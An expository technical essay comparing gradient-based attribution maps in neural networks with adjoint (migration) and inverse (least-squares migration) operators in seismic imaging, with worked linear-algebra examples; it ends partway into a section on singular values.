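# Gradient-based attributions as adjoints rather than inverses of network computation

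## Adjoints, inverses and network gradients

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as scores for a thousand kinds of object. Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining that calculation. A researcher picks one output, computes how fast it changes as each input value changes, and displays the results as a heat map over the photograph or, for text, as a score on each word. These rates of change come from backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks. Such maps remain in everyday use. *STAR* (2026), a paper on robot control, uses input gradients to check whether a robot's next movement relies on the pixels of the object in its task, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches them.

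Backpropagation runs from the output to the input by applying adjoints, not inverses. The inverse of a linear calculation recovers the input from the output, while the adjoint, which in the simplest setting is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, generally doesn't recover the input. It is therefore a mistake to read a heat map as the calculation run in reverse, from the answer "dog" back to the part of the picture that produced it. Geophysicists use both operations to make pictures of underground rock from recorded echoes. They call the adjoint picture migration and the inversion picture least-squares migration.

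### Two unknowns and two instruments

Suppose we can measure two quantities, m₁ and m₂, only indirectly, through two instruments. One reads their sum, and the other reads a tenth of m₂. The readings are d = Lm, where L = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]] is the forward operator, which maps the unknown quantities to the readings. If the true m is (1, 0), then d is also (1, 0).

The adjoint of L is the operator L* that satisfies ⟨Lm, d⟩ = ⟨m, L*d⟩ for every m and d, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. With this inner product, the adjoint is the transpose, Lᵀ = [[1, 0], [1, 0.1]]. A different metric would give a different adjoint. To test the equality, take m = (2, 3) and d = (1, 4). Then Lm is (5, 0.3), and its inner product with d is 6.2. Lᵀd is (1, 1.4), and its inner product with m is also 6.2. In *Basic operators and adjoints*, the geophysicist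 Jon Claerbout recommends running this test with random numbers on any two computer programs that should be adjoint to each other. On small problems, every relative mismatch of 10⁻⁵ or more that he met turned out to come from a conceptual or programming error.

The adjoint maps the readings (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is a poor estimate of the true unknowns. Each entry of Lᵀd is the inner product of the readings with one column of L, so it measures how well the readings match those that one unknown would produce by itself. A unit of m₁ produces (1, 0) and a unit of m₂ produces (1, 0.1). These are nearly the same, so readings that m₁ alone produced match both.

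The inverse, L⁻¹ = [[1, −10], [0, 10]], undoes L exactly and returns (1, 0). Since d = Lm, the adjoint image is LᵀLm, which is the truth blurred and reweighted by the normal operator, LᵀL. Here LᵀL is [[1, 1], [1, 1.01]], so a truth of (1, 0) gives the image (1, 1), and a truth of (0, 1) gives (1, 1.01). Someone who saw only the images could hardly tell the two truths apart. For a square L whose normal operator is the identity matrix, the adjoint is the inverse. Claerbout's example is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies.

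In this example, the inverse does better than the adjoint when the readings are exact, but it is more sensitive to error. If the second reading is off by 0.1, so that d = (1, 0.1), the adjoint image barely changes, to (1, 1.01). The inverse multiplies the second reading by ten to recover m₂, so it also multiplies the error by ten and gives (0, 1). This answer fits the readings perfectly but puts everything in the wrong place. Claerbout remarks that in practice the adjoint sometimes does a better job than the inverse because it tolerates imperfect and incomplete data.

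Damping is the usual compromise. It allows some misfit to the readings d to keep m small, by minimizing ‖Lm − d‖² + λ‖m‖², where λ sets the penalty on large m. The solution is (LᵀL + λI)⁻¹Lᵀd, where I is the identity matrix.

| Method | Readings (1, 0) | Readings (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint, Lᵀd | (1, 1) | (1, 1.01) |
| Inverse, L⁻¹d | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Damped, λ = 0.1 | (0.50, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.50) |
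| Damped, λ = 0.001 | (0.92, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.92) |

With λ = 0.1, the error has little effect, but the answer barely separates the two unknowns. With λ = 0.001, the clean readings give nearly the true answer, but the noisy readings give nearly its opposite. As λ grows very large, the damped answer shrinks towards a scaled copy of the adjoint image. Increasing λ therefore moves the answer from the inverse, which amplifies error, towards the adjoint, which mixes the unknowns, but no value of λ makes the second instrument more accurate.

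Without that instrument, L becomes the single row [1, 1]. The unknowns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give the reading 1. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the unknown leaves the reading unchanged, and these multiples form the null space of L. An operator with a nonzero null space has no true inverse, but it has a pseudoinverse, which returns the smallest of the unknowns that best fit the observation. Here that is (0.5, 0.5), a reasonable answer but still not (1, 0), which fits the reading equally well and is passed over only because it is larger.

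For larger problems, Claerbout gives two standard inversion formulas. (LᵀL)⁻¹Lᵀd usually suits problems with more data than unknowns, and Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹d those with fewer. Both include the adjoint Lᵀ as one step, and the practical question is whether applying the adjoint alone is enough.

### What backpropagation computes

A trained network with fixed weights is a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. It is nonlinear, but near a given input x it is approximately linear in a small change v: f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + Jv. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. The outputs can also be features inside the network. J takes the place of L, but it is valid only near x and relates changes in the input to changes in the output.

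Software uses J without constructing the full matrix. A Jacobian-vector product, or JVP, takes a change v in the input and returns Jv, the change in the output. A vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, takes a vector u with one number for each output and returns Jᵀu. *You Only Linearize Once* (Radul, Paszke and colleagues, 2022) defines the VJP by the identity ⟨u, Jv⟩ = ⟨Jᵀu, v⟩, which is also the definition of the adjoint.

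Backpropagation is a chain of vector-Jacobian products (VJPs). For example, a network with one hidden layer might compute h = ReLU(W₁x) and output y = W₂h, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Close to x, the ReLU acts as a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, so the Jacobian is J = W₂DW₁. Transposing a product reverses its order, so Jᵀu = W₁ᵀDW₂ᵀu. Backpropagation evaluates this from right to left, starting with u at the output. It multiplies by W₂ᵀ, zeroes the entries for hidden units that are off, and multiplies by W₁ᵀ. It never divides by a weight or solves an equation, as inversion would require.

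Convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across an image, follow the same rule. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the backward step slides the same grid, flipped. Claerbout lists this pair of operations for earth data as convolution and its adjoint, cross-correlation.

The transpose is popular because it takes little computation. For a network with a single output, one VJP with u = 1 yields the derivatives with respect to all n inputs, whereas JVPs would need n runs, as Radul and colleagues note. Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Automatic Differentiation*, show how to apply the inverse instead, computing J⁻¹ times a vector with about as much computation as a JVP or VJP, provided that J is square and invertible and that no stage of the calculation holds fewer than n live values. For an image classifier, J is not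 square. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers and a thousand-class classifier returns 1,000 scores, so the null space of J has at least 149,528 dimensions. Even where the inverse exists, it can be as sensitive as L⁻¹ was above. Pearlmutter and Siskind work through a system that evolves in time and find that if the forward calculation is stable, its inverse is unstable.

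The heat map usually called a saliency map comes from Simonyan and colleagues. They started from a linear class score, S(I) = wᵀI + b, in which the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel of the image I. A deep network is not linear, so they used a linear approximation near a given image, with the gradient of the score as w. One backward pass computes this gradient. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel in the map changes the score a lot.

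In "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks", Simonyan et al. expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. They tested this in a 2013 object-localisation competition, using a network trained only on image labels. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained on object locations. This respectable result supports a rough link between gradients and object location. It is weak evidence about any single pixel, because a separate colour-segmentation program extended the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients to the rest of the object.

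Now let L be the Jacobian of a network with two pixels and two internal features, the first of which adds the two pixels. Given the input (1, 0), the first feature responds with 1. Backpropagation from that feature computes Lᵀ(1, 0) = (1, 1). These numbers are the correct rates of change of the feature with respect to each pixel, but they are wrong as a picture of what activated it, because the second pixel was dark.

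The comparison with imaging has two limits. First, a geophysicist applies the adjoint to a recorded signal, while a saliency map applies it to a vector with a 1 in the slot of the chosen class, whatever score the network gave. The two happen to coincide in the tiny network. Second, for a single class score, J is a single row wᵀ, whose pseudoinverse is w/(wᵀw). This is the gradient rescaled, so replacing the adjoint with the pseudoinverse would not change the pattern in the saliency map. The two operations produce different patterns when the inversion uses several outputs together or draws on knowledge of how real inputs vary.

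Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make part of this connection in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They identify the saliency gradient as the machine-learning counterpart of adjoint sensitivity in weather forecasting, where the transpose of a linearized forecast model carries the sensitivity of one forecast quantity back to the initial conditions. The comparison with seismic images is a further inference from the shared algebra, since Claerbout writes about earth data and Simonyan and colleagues write about photographs.

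### Four kinds of claim

People use gradient maps to back up statements of quite different sorts. Suppose a classifier has labelled a photograph "dog".

| Claim | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How an output would change if the input changed slightly | Brightening this patch of fur a little would raise the "dog" score |
| Contribution | How an output, or its difference from a baseline, divides among the inputs | Compared with a plain grey image, the muzzle accounts for a third of the "dog" score |
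| Content | What input structure an internal feature represents | This unit in the tenth layer represents floppy ears |
| Association | Which inputs are statistically related to the target in the data | In the training photographs, leashes appear more often with dogs than without |

Of these four claims, sensitivity is the easiest to support with an adjoint, because the gradient is by definition the response to a small change. Even so, the wording tends to be imprecise. *Introduction to Computer Vision* defines the gradient correctly but, in the same sentence, describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at", which could mean any of the four. *STAR* investigates whether an action relies on an object's pixels, but describes its result more carefully, as an increase in local sensitivity to them.

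Even in a linear model, the gradient alone does not measure how much each input contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasting capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into x₂. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and x₂ for only $10,000, so x₁ contributed more despite its smaller gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the correct contributions here and in the two-pixel network, where (1, 1) times (1, 0) gives (1, 0), but it does not work for every function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part,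 the gradient is zero and so is the gradient times the input, although the input is responsible for the entire rise.

Sensitivity and contribution scores can differ widely in practice. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow, and compared attribution scores at 500 states. The correlation between signed sensitivity scores and signed scores from the gradient-times-input family lay between −0.08 and 0.02. A contribution also depends on a baseline chosen by the user. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. The terminology is also confusing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, reserves "saliency" for contribution scores and uses "sensitivity" for the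 plain gradient that Simonyan and colleagues displayed as a saliency map.

J contains only the network's derivatives, so it cannot show whether an input is associated with the target in the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂, where Y is the target and X₂ is a nuisance independent of Y. The best prediction of Y is X₁ + X₂, whose gradient is (1, 1), the same as for the first feature of the tiny network. Yet X₂ carries no information about Y by itself, and the model uses it only to cancel the nuisance in X₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues suggest lighting and weather as likely suppressors in photographs. The gradient is still correct about sensitivity, since changing X₂ alone would change the output. But if X₂ changed in the world with Y fixed,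 X₁ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same. The same weights could also occur with two independent inputs that each carry information about the target, and inspecting the weights could not distinguish the two cases.

That leaves content, where it is most tempting to treat the backward pass as an inverse. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) produced its images with a close relative of backpropagation and presented them as revealing the input stimuli that excite a given feature map, one of the grids of responses inside the network. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, objected that a gradient shows how a network extracts a signal from its input, not what the signal looks like. They sort explanations into those of the function, the signal and the attribution, which are close to sensitivity,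 content and contribution here. Their argument for why the signal is hard to get is the one-instrument problem again. Suppose a linear unit with weights w responds with y, and take any vector u for which wᵀu is not zero. Then u·y/(wᵀu) is an input that produces exactly that response. There are infinitely many such inputs, including the rescaled gradient, and the unit's response is not enough to choose among them, so Kindermans and colleagues used the data to choose.

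## How seismic imaging separates migration from inversion

A reflection survey works much like sonar. A crew at the surface sets off a small explosion or runs a vibrating truck; geophysicists call either one a shot. Part of the wave bounces back wherever the rock changes abruptly, and hundreds or thousands of receivers record the motion of the ground for a few seconds after the shot. The crew then moves the source and repeats the process. The recordings show when each echo reached each receiver and how strong it was, but not where it came from.

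A single echo only slightly narrows down that place. Suppose the source and receiver are side by side, waves travel at 2,000 metres per second, and an echo arrives after one second. The wave has travelled 2,000 metres out and back, so the reflector is 1,000 metres away, but in a vertical slice through the ground it could be anywhere on a half-circle beneath the instruments. If the source and receiver are apart, the half-circle becomes half an ellipse. To make an image, geophysicists have to combine thousands of these curves.

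### A linear model of the echoes

Geophysicists usually split the unknown earth into two parts. One is a smooth background, estimated beforehand, which sets the speed of the waves and so their travel times. The other is m, the small, sharp departures from the background that produce echoes. In both migration and least-squares migration, geophysicists take the background as given and look for m.

Let s₀ be the squared slowness of the background, which is one divided by the wave speed squared. A source q produces a wavefield u₀ that obeys the wave equation, s₀ ∂²u₀/∂t² − ∇²u₀ = q, where ∇² measures how the field curves in space. Adding m to s₀ changes the wavefield by a small amount u. If we drop the product of m and u, since both are small, what remains is

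s₀ ∂²u/∂t² − ∇²u = −m ∂²u₀/∂t².

The left side is the same wave equation as before. The right side acts as a source. When the incoming wave shakes a point where m is not zero, that point sends out new waves in proportion to m. This is the Born approximation. It ignores waves that bounce more than once, which makes the echoes linear in m, so that d = Lm. Here d is the recordings minus what the background alone predicts.

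The forward operator L = PGS has three steps. S multiplies m by −∂²u₀/∂t² at each point and time to give the new sources. G solves the wave equation for the waves these sources produce. P samples those waves at the receivers.

### Reverse-time migration

Reverse-time migration makes an image from the recordings by simulating waves in the background. Herrmann (2026), in *Reverse-Time Migration*, a lecture for geophysics students, lists four steps:

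1. Simulate the wave from the source, forward in time, and keep the wavefield.
2. Inject the recordings at the receiver positions in reverse time order, and simulate the waves they produce.
3. At every point underground, multiply the two wavefields moment by moment and add up the products. This is their cross-correlation. Add the results for all shots.
4. Filter the sum to remove smooth artifacts.

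At a reflector, the source wave and the echo run backward in time are present at the same moment, so their products add up to a large number. Elsewhere, the two are mostly present at different times, and the sum stays small.

The first three steps apply the adjoint of L, Lᵀ = SᵀGᵀPᵀ. P samples the wavefield at the receivers, so Pᵀ injects the recordings at the receiver positions. Gᵀ solves the wave equation from the last moment to the first, because transposing a calculation that steps forward in time gives one that steps backward. S multiplies m(x) by −∂²u₀(x,t)/∂t² at each time t, so Sᵀ multiplies by the same factor and sums over time. If w is the backward wavefield, the image at x is −∫ w(x,t) ∂²u₀(x,t)/∂t² dt. This is the cross-correlation in step 3, with the source wavefield differentiated twice.

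According to the lecture notes *Adjoint-state methods*, w is generally a different field from the real echo run in reverse, because the receivers sampled the real wavefield at only a few places. It is introduced because it makes the computation convenient. The notes add that the image is not the m that produced the data.

The transpose is popular in both seismic imaging and neural networks because it saves computation. Herrmann considers a model with a million grid points and a thousand shots. Changing one grid point at a time to find how the misfit to the data depends on each would take a billion wave simulations. The adjoint method takes two per shot, or 2,000 in all.

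The first digital migration methods, from around 1970, associated each recorded value with the surface of points it could have come from, according to *Backprojection versus backpropagation in multidimensional linearized inversion* (Esmersoy and Miller, 1989). Jon Claerbout later stated the imaging principle behind step 3, that a reflector lies where the downgoing wave and the echo coincide. The link between migration and data fitting came only in the 1980s. *A review of the adjoint-state method for computing the gradient* (Plessix, 2006) credits Lailly (1983) and Tarantola (1984) with discovering that the gradient of the misfit is a migration.

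Their result can be derived in two lines in the linear case. The misfit is ½‖Lm − d‖², and its gradient with respect to m is Lᵀ(Lm − d). For an empty image, m = 0, the gradient is −Lᵀd, so the first step of gradient descent produces a multiple of Lᵀd, the migration image. Least-squares migration continues the fit with more steps. Full-waveform inversion also updates the background speed, recomputing the wavefields each time.

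Stolt and Weglein (1985) observed that some geophysicists thought of migration as strictly imaging, while others considered it an inversion that yields maps of local reflectivity. This section distinguishes the two by whether the operator is Lᵀ or an approximate inverse of L, whatever an author calls it.

### The adjoint-state method and backpropagation

Seismologists compute such gradients with the adjoint-state method. Plessix traces the method to control theory and to work by Chavent in 1974. Abreu (2024), in *Understanding the Adjoint Method in Seismology*, traces it further back, to a 1953 textbook in which Morse and Feshbach used what they called an "arbitrary trick" to pair an oscillator that loses energy to friction with an imaginary partner that gains energy.

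In Plessix's recipe, a forward calculation produces states u that satisfy F(u, m) = 0, where m is the set of parameters, and an objective E depends on the states. In a seismic survey, u is the wavefield at every moment, and E is its misfit to the recordings. Solving one linear system, (∂F/∂u)*p = ∂E/∂u, then gives the adjoint state p. Combining p with ∂F/∂m gives the gradient of E with respect to all the parameters at once.

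The recipe gives backpropagation when the states are the layers of a neural network. Let layer k compute zₖ = fₖ(zₖ₋₁), with Jacobian Jₖ, and let E depend on the last layer. The matrix ∂F/∂u then has identity matrices on its diagonal and −Jₖ just below them. Its transpose has −Jₖᵀ just above the diagonal, so solving the system must start at the last layer, where p = ∂E/∂z, and work backward using pₖ₋₁ = Jₖᵀpₖ. These steps are the chain of vector-Jacobian products from the previous section.

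*The connection between the adjoint method in FWI and the backpropagation*, a web page with working code, treats each time step of a wave simulation as a layer of a recurrent network, which applies the same calculation repeatedly. Its example runs a simulation of 1,600 time steps in PyTorch, a standard program for training networks, and computes the gradient by ordinary backpropagation. The gradient matches a sensitivity map that Tromp, Tape and Liu published in 2005 using the adjoint method. The computation uses almost all the available memory because PyTorch stores the whole forward wavefield, which seismologists usually compress or recompute.

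In this demonstration, the rock properties take the place of the network's weights, so the gradient is like the one used in training, whereas a saliency map is a gradient with respect to the input. The same backward pass computes both gradients. The adjoint state at the input is the saliency map, and combining the adjoint state at each layer with the values that entered the layer gives the gradient for its weights. The cross-correlation in migration is a combination of this kind.

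### What the normal operator does to an image

If the recordings are exactly Lm, the migration image is LᵀLm. *Least-squares migration of incomplete reflection data* (Nemeth, Wu and Schuster, 1999) gives the entries of LᵀL for Kirchhoff migration, a faster method that uses travel times instead of simulated waves.

The diagonal entries determine how bright each point appears. For one source and one receiver, the entry for a point is proportional to A_s²A_r², where A_s is the amplitude remaining after the wave travels from the source to the point, and A_r is the amplitude remaining after it travels from the point to the receiver. In uniform rock, amplitude is inversely proportional to distance. If the source and receiver are in the same place, a point reflector directly below them therefore appears 16 times fainter at twice the depth, even though the rock is the same. Practical Kirchhoff programs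 usually correct for this loss. The entry also grows with the number of sources and receivers that cover the point, so well-covered areas look brighter than their less-covered neighbours.

The off-diagonal entries of LᵀL blur the image. Each column is a point-spread function, the image that a single point reflector would produce. With one source and one receiver, that image is an ellipse of all the places that fit the travel time. With recordings from more positions, the ellipses reinforce each other at the true point and cancel elsewhere. If recordings are missing, the cancellation is incomplete and pieces of the ellipses remain as curved streaks, which can look like layers of rock. Geophysicists call this pattern the acquisition footprint because it comes from where the crew put its instruments.

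Herrmann (2026), in *Least-Squares Migration*, a companion lecture, lists the causes:

| Cause | Effect on the migration image |
|---|---|
| The survey covers a limited stretch of ground | Brightness depends on the slope of a layer |
| Gaps between sources and between receivers | Acquisition footprint |
| Waves weaken as they spread | Deep layers look faint |
| The source emits a limited range of frequencies | Fine detail is missing |
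| Wave speed varies from place to place | The blur changes across the image |

The reflectors still usually appear in the right places. *Adjoint-state methods* explains that LᵀL "does not move singularities around", where the singularities are the sharp edges in m. This result concerns only the positions of the edges, not whether LᵀL is numerically close to the identity. It holds only when the background is smooth and close to the truth, and there are enough sources or receivers. A migration image is then good evidence that a reflector exists at a certain place, but poor evidence that it is twice as strong as another one.

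Migration positions reflectors reliably because of the physics of waves in a smooth background, not because of the algebra of adjoints. A network also has a normal operator, JᵀJ, but the definition of the adjoint does not prevent it from spreading one pixel's effect over distant pixels. The position of a bright spot in a gradient map therefore cannot be assumed to be as reliable as a reflector's position.

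### Least-squares migration in data space

If an image m is right, the data it predicts, Lm, should match the recordings. Kazemi and Sacchi (2018) note in *Block row recursive least squares migration* that a migration image captures the main structures but predicts the data poorly.

Least-squares migration uses the mismatch to improve the image. The program predicts the echoes with L, subtracts them from the recordings, migrates the difference with Lᵀ, and adds a suitable multiple of the result to the image. It repeats this cycle, usually with the conjugate-gradient method, which chooses efficient directions for each step. The program never has to write out LᵀL, which would be infeasible for a large survey. Herrmann puts a typical three-dimensional image at 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ points, so LᵀL would have 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ entries.

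Nemeth and colleagues minimized ‖Lm − d‖² + ε²‖C(m − m₀)‖². The second term is regularization, where ε sets its strength, m₀ is a prior guess, and C determines which features it discourages. By their count, n iterations take as much computation as 1 + 2n migrations. The last column of the table gives this count for their tests.

| Test by Nemeth and colleagues | Iterations | Misfit | Cost in migrations |
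|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 12 point reflectors, short survey | 51 | down to 0.1% | 103 |
| Synthetic, Overthrust model with complex geology | 31 | down to 1% | 63 |
| Ground-penetrating radar in Utah, with a gap | 20 | 36% to 0.5% | 41 |
| The same radar line, using one recording in four | 20 | 34% to 0.3% | 41 |
| Sources in a Texas borehole | 20 | 79% to 17% | 41 |

In the first synthetic test, every point reflector had strength 1 and the rest of the ground had strength 0. Least-squares migration brought the image closer to these values and removed many of the streaks. In another test, the researchers dropped every second recording. After 37 iterations, the image had a much weaker footprint, and they could use it to predict the missing recordings accurately.

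A third synthetic test had two gaps in the line of receivers. When Nemeth and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, as if receivers there had recorded silence, the fit took many iterations and the image stayed out of focus. Leaving the gaps out of the equations made the fit faster and the image sharper. Some artifacts remained, and the researchers removed them with regularization that penalized everything except the columns containing the reflectors and their neighbours. This worked well, but it required knowing where the reflectors were, which nobody knows in a real survey.

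The radar study is better evidence because the ground was real and partly visible. Radar uses radio waves instead of sound, but the imaging problem is the same. The researchers surveyed a sand bar left by an ancient lake and had no recordings along 12 metres of one line. Migration produced ellipses in the image below this gap. After 20 iterations of least-squares migration, the ellipses were weaker and the gap in the image was as wide as the gap in the recordings. The researchers took this match as a sign of better sideways resolution.

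They then kept only every fourth recording. Migration now showed false layers at slopes that made no geological sense. Least-squares migration, regularized to favour the gentle slope of the upper layers, suppressed these, and its predicted recordings agreed well with the full set, including those left out. The agreement with the omitted recordings is stronger evidence, because a flexible model can easily fit the recordings it was given. The researchers saw gently sloping layers above steeper ones in the finished images from all the lines, and a nearby gravel quarry confirmed this.

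The main objection to iterating was the amount of computation it required. In 1999, Nemeth and colleagues considered a few tens of iterations too much for many data sets. Computers have improved since then, but the simulations have also become more demanding. Yang and Ji (2025), in *A comparative study of data- and image- domain LSRTM under velocity-impedance parametrization*, ran ten iterations on a three-dimensional synthetic model with 256 shots and 40,000 receivers per shot. They report much better images and amplitudes than migration, but every iteration had to repeat the simulation of every shot.

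### Corrections in image space

The alternative is to remove the blur from the finished migration image instead of working with the recordings. The method places isolated point reflectors on a coarse grid, predicts their echoes with L, and migrates those echoes with Lᵀ. The resulting image shows many point-spread functions at once, and the method interpolates between them to approximate the rest of LᵀL. It then looks for the m that gives the observed migration image when blurred in this way. Yang and Ji estimate that this takes about as much computation as two migrations, which would be a large reduction.

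Their comparison shows that the image-space shortcut can give worse results. They used the synthetic Marmousi model, a standard test with complicated geology, and tried to recover the wave speed and the impedance (speed times density) at each point. Fifteen iterations in data space recovered both well. In image space, 100 iterations reduced the misfit to about 5%, but the images were still unsatisfactory. A second shortcut, which estimates a deblurring filter by migrating the image a second time, gave no useful information about the structure.

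The approximate LᵀL caused the problem. The point-spread functions for speed stretched along the wave paths and overlapped, and speed and impedance also leaked into each other's images. When Yang and Ji solved for impedance alone, whose point-spread functions are compact, the image-space methods came close to the data-space result. When they solved for both properties, a low misfit meant only that the answer agreed with a poor approximation of the blur.

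A correction that takes even less computation divides the migration image, point by point, by an estimate of how strongly the waves illuminated each point. Claerbout gives a simple case where this correction is enough. A boat crosses a lake, measuring the depth along its track, and the measurements are used to map the depth on a grid. The forward operator copies the depth of each cell to the soundings made there, so the adjoint adds up the soundings in each cell. If three soundings of 11, 12 and 13 metres fall in one cell and one of 30 metres falls in another, the adjoint gives 36 and 30, so the shallower cell looks deeper because it has more soundings. Dividing by the number of soundings gives the correct averages, 12 and 30, but gives no value for cells without soundings.

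For the lake, the normal operator is diagonal, so the division is a complete least-squares inversion, but the normal operator for a seismic survey is not diagonal. Geophysicists call this division illumination compensation. Herrmann explains that it evens out the loss of brightness with depth and brightens the dimmest areas. It can't sharpen the image, and it fails near complex structures such as the sides of salt bodies.

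The same division can speed up the full inversion when used as a preconditioner, a rescaling that makes the iterations more effective. The reported benefit varies. Nemeth and colleagues needed a few tens of iterations with a diagonal preconditioner and estimate that they would have needed a few hundred without it. For a salt model, Herrmann gives rough figures of more than 50 iterations with no correction and five to eight with one that also depends on the slope of the layers. Yang and Ji, however, found only a slight improvement from a diagonal correction.

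### How geophysicists check their operators and images

The dot-product test compares two inner products, as in the previous section's numerical example, to check whether the programs for L and its adjoint match. The Stanford Exploration Project's *Dot-product test for validity of an adjoint* recommends running it on a scaled-down problem, which is faster and makes errors at the edges easier to detect because there are far fewer interior points. L can include approximations as long as the adjoint includes the matching ones.

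The test is valuable because a slightly wrong adjoint may still produce plausible images, and a team could accept poor results for years. But the test only shows that two programs are transposes of each other. A correct adjoint computed with the wrong wave speed still passes, and passing doesn't show whether LᵀL is close to the identity.

Geophysicists use point-spread tests to see how much migration blurs an image. They put a single point reflector into the model, predict its echoes and migrate them. The image can separate neighbouring features where the result is a compact spot, but not where it is a long streak. The blur varies with location, so one test is not enough. Herrmann shows spots that spread out at depth and next to a salt body. The test uses the same L to predict the echoes and to migrate them, so it shows the blur that would occur if the assumed background were exactly right.

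Checkerboard tests apply the same idea with a larger pattern. They are especially common in tomography, which maps wave speed from travel times. The researcher fills the model with squares of alternating high and low values, computes the data that a real survey would have recorded, inverts them, and checks where the squares reappear. Areas of poor resolution are easy to see because the squares smear together there.

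The opposite conclusion is less safe, because an inversion can recover a checkerboard perfectly and miss much simpler patterns. For example, if instruments record only the differences between neighbouring cells in a row of four, the checkerboard (1, −1, 1, −1) gives the data (2, −2, 2), and the pseudoinverse recovers the checkerboard exactly. The uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (0, 0, 0), and the pseudoinverse returns all zeros. A good checkerboard result therefore shows only that the survey can recover that checkerboard, and other shapes and sizes need their own tests. Like the point-spread test, the checkerboard test does not detect errors in L, and if the researcher adds no noise, it does not show the effect of noise either.

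### The case for the adjoint, and how inversion fails

Claerbout defends the adjoint by pointing out that it undoes the forward operator's time shifts, which determine where things appear. The inverse also undoes these shifts, but it amplifies noise by restoring the frequencies that the forward operator weakened. Claerbout adds in *Adjoint operators* that an adjoint is easy to compute, while computing an inverse is complicated and full of pitfalls.

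For example, suppose the forward operator leaves the coarse part of an image unchanged but reduces the fine detail to a hundredth of its strength, so that a detail of size 1 arrives as 0.01. If the noise is also 0.01, the inverse multiplies both by 100 and returns a detail of size 1 with noise of size 1. The adjoint multiplies both by 0.01, so both nearly vanish. The detail is no easier to recognize in one result than in the other, but noise covers the inverse image, while the adjoint image still shows the coarse part clearly.

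Claerbout advises deciding case by case whether to stop at the adjoint, compute the full inverse, or stop partway. A common way to stop partway is to end the iterations early. The strongest components of the image settle first and the weak, noise-prone ones later, so stopping early acts as regularization, much like the damping in the previous section. For good-quality seismic data, Nemeth and colleagues suggest stopping at a misfit of 1% to 3%, when the residual is evenly spread and no larger than the noise. They call the choice an interpretive decision and list robustness to noise among the improvements their method still needed.

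A wrong background speed does more damage, and a good fit can hide it. Nemeth and colleagues repeated their test with 12 point reflectors using a speed 10% too low. The first iterations removed some of the streaks and improved the image slightly, but later ones made it worse because the inversion fitted echoes that arrived at the wrong times by adding structures that did not exist. The misfit still fell to 0.18%, so the best-fitting image was less accurate than an earlier one with a worse fit. Nemeth and colleagues name two signs of a wrong speed. The image improves slightly and then deteriorates, and the fit improves much more slowly than it does with the correct speed.

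The migration image in this test was also wrong, since Lᵀ uses the same speed. But migration applies the error only once, while the inversion keeps adjusting the image until the predicted echoes match the recorded ones despite the error. *Least-squares migration in the presence of velocity errors* proposes a partial remedy, which is to shift the predicted echoes to line up with the recorded ones and then fit only the differences in strength. This gave better-focused images on synthetic and field data, especially when time shifts could explain the mismatch.

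Waves that L leaves out cause a similar problem. In the Overthrust test, Nemeth and colleagues imaged a vertical slice through a three-dimensional model, and some echoes came from outside the slice. The final image fitted the data to within 1%, but one of these echoes appeared in it as what looked like a poorly focused reflector.

Finally, some parts of the ground send back no usable echo, for example because a salt body above them deflects the waves. Kazemi, Trad and colleagues (2019), in *Least-squares RTM of a seismic-while-drilling dataset*, point out that such a region lies in the null space of the operator, so least-squares migration can't recover it. Regularization could fill the region with something smooth, but only from the researcher's assumptions. They propose collecting different data by using the vibration of a drill bit as a source deep underground. In a synthetic test, they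 placed ten such sources at a depth of about 6.4 kilometres, with 1,500 receivers at the surface, and imaged the structures in ten iterations. The waves started below some of the obstacles and reached the surface along paths that no surface shot could provide.

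## Theory of the gap between a network's gradient and its inverse

Least-squares migration improves on migration by undoing the blur and uneven weighting that LᵀL introduces. Whether a similar step would improve a gradient map depends on how unevenly the network's Jacobian J responds to different changes in the input, and on how many outputs the map starts from.

### Singular values

Every matrix J has a singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular patterns of input change, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are perpendicular patterns of output change. J turns vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, where the singular value σᵢ, which is never negative, is the amount of amplification. Both the adjoint Jᵀ and the pseudoinverse J⁺ turn uᵢ back into vᵢ, but the adjoint multiplies by σᵢ and the pseudoinverse divides by it:

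Jᵀuᵢ = σᵢvᵢ and J⁺uᵢ = vᵢ/σᵢ, for σᵢ > 0.

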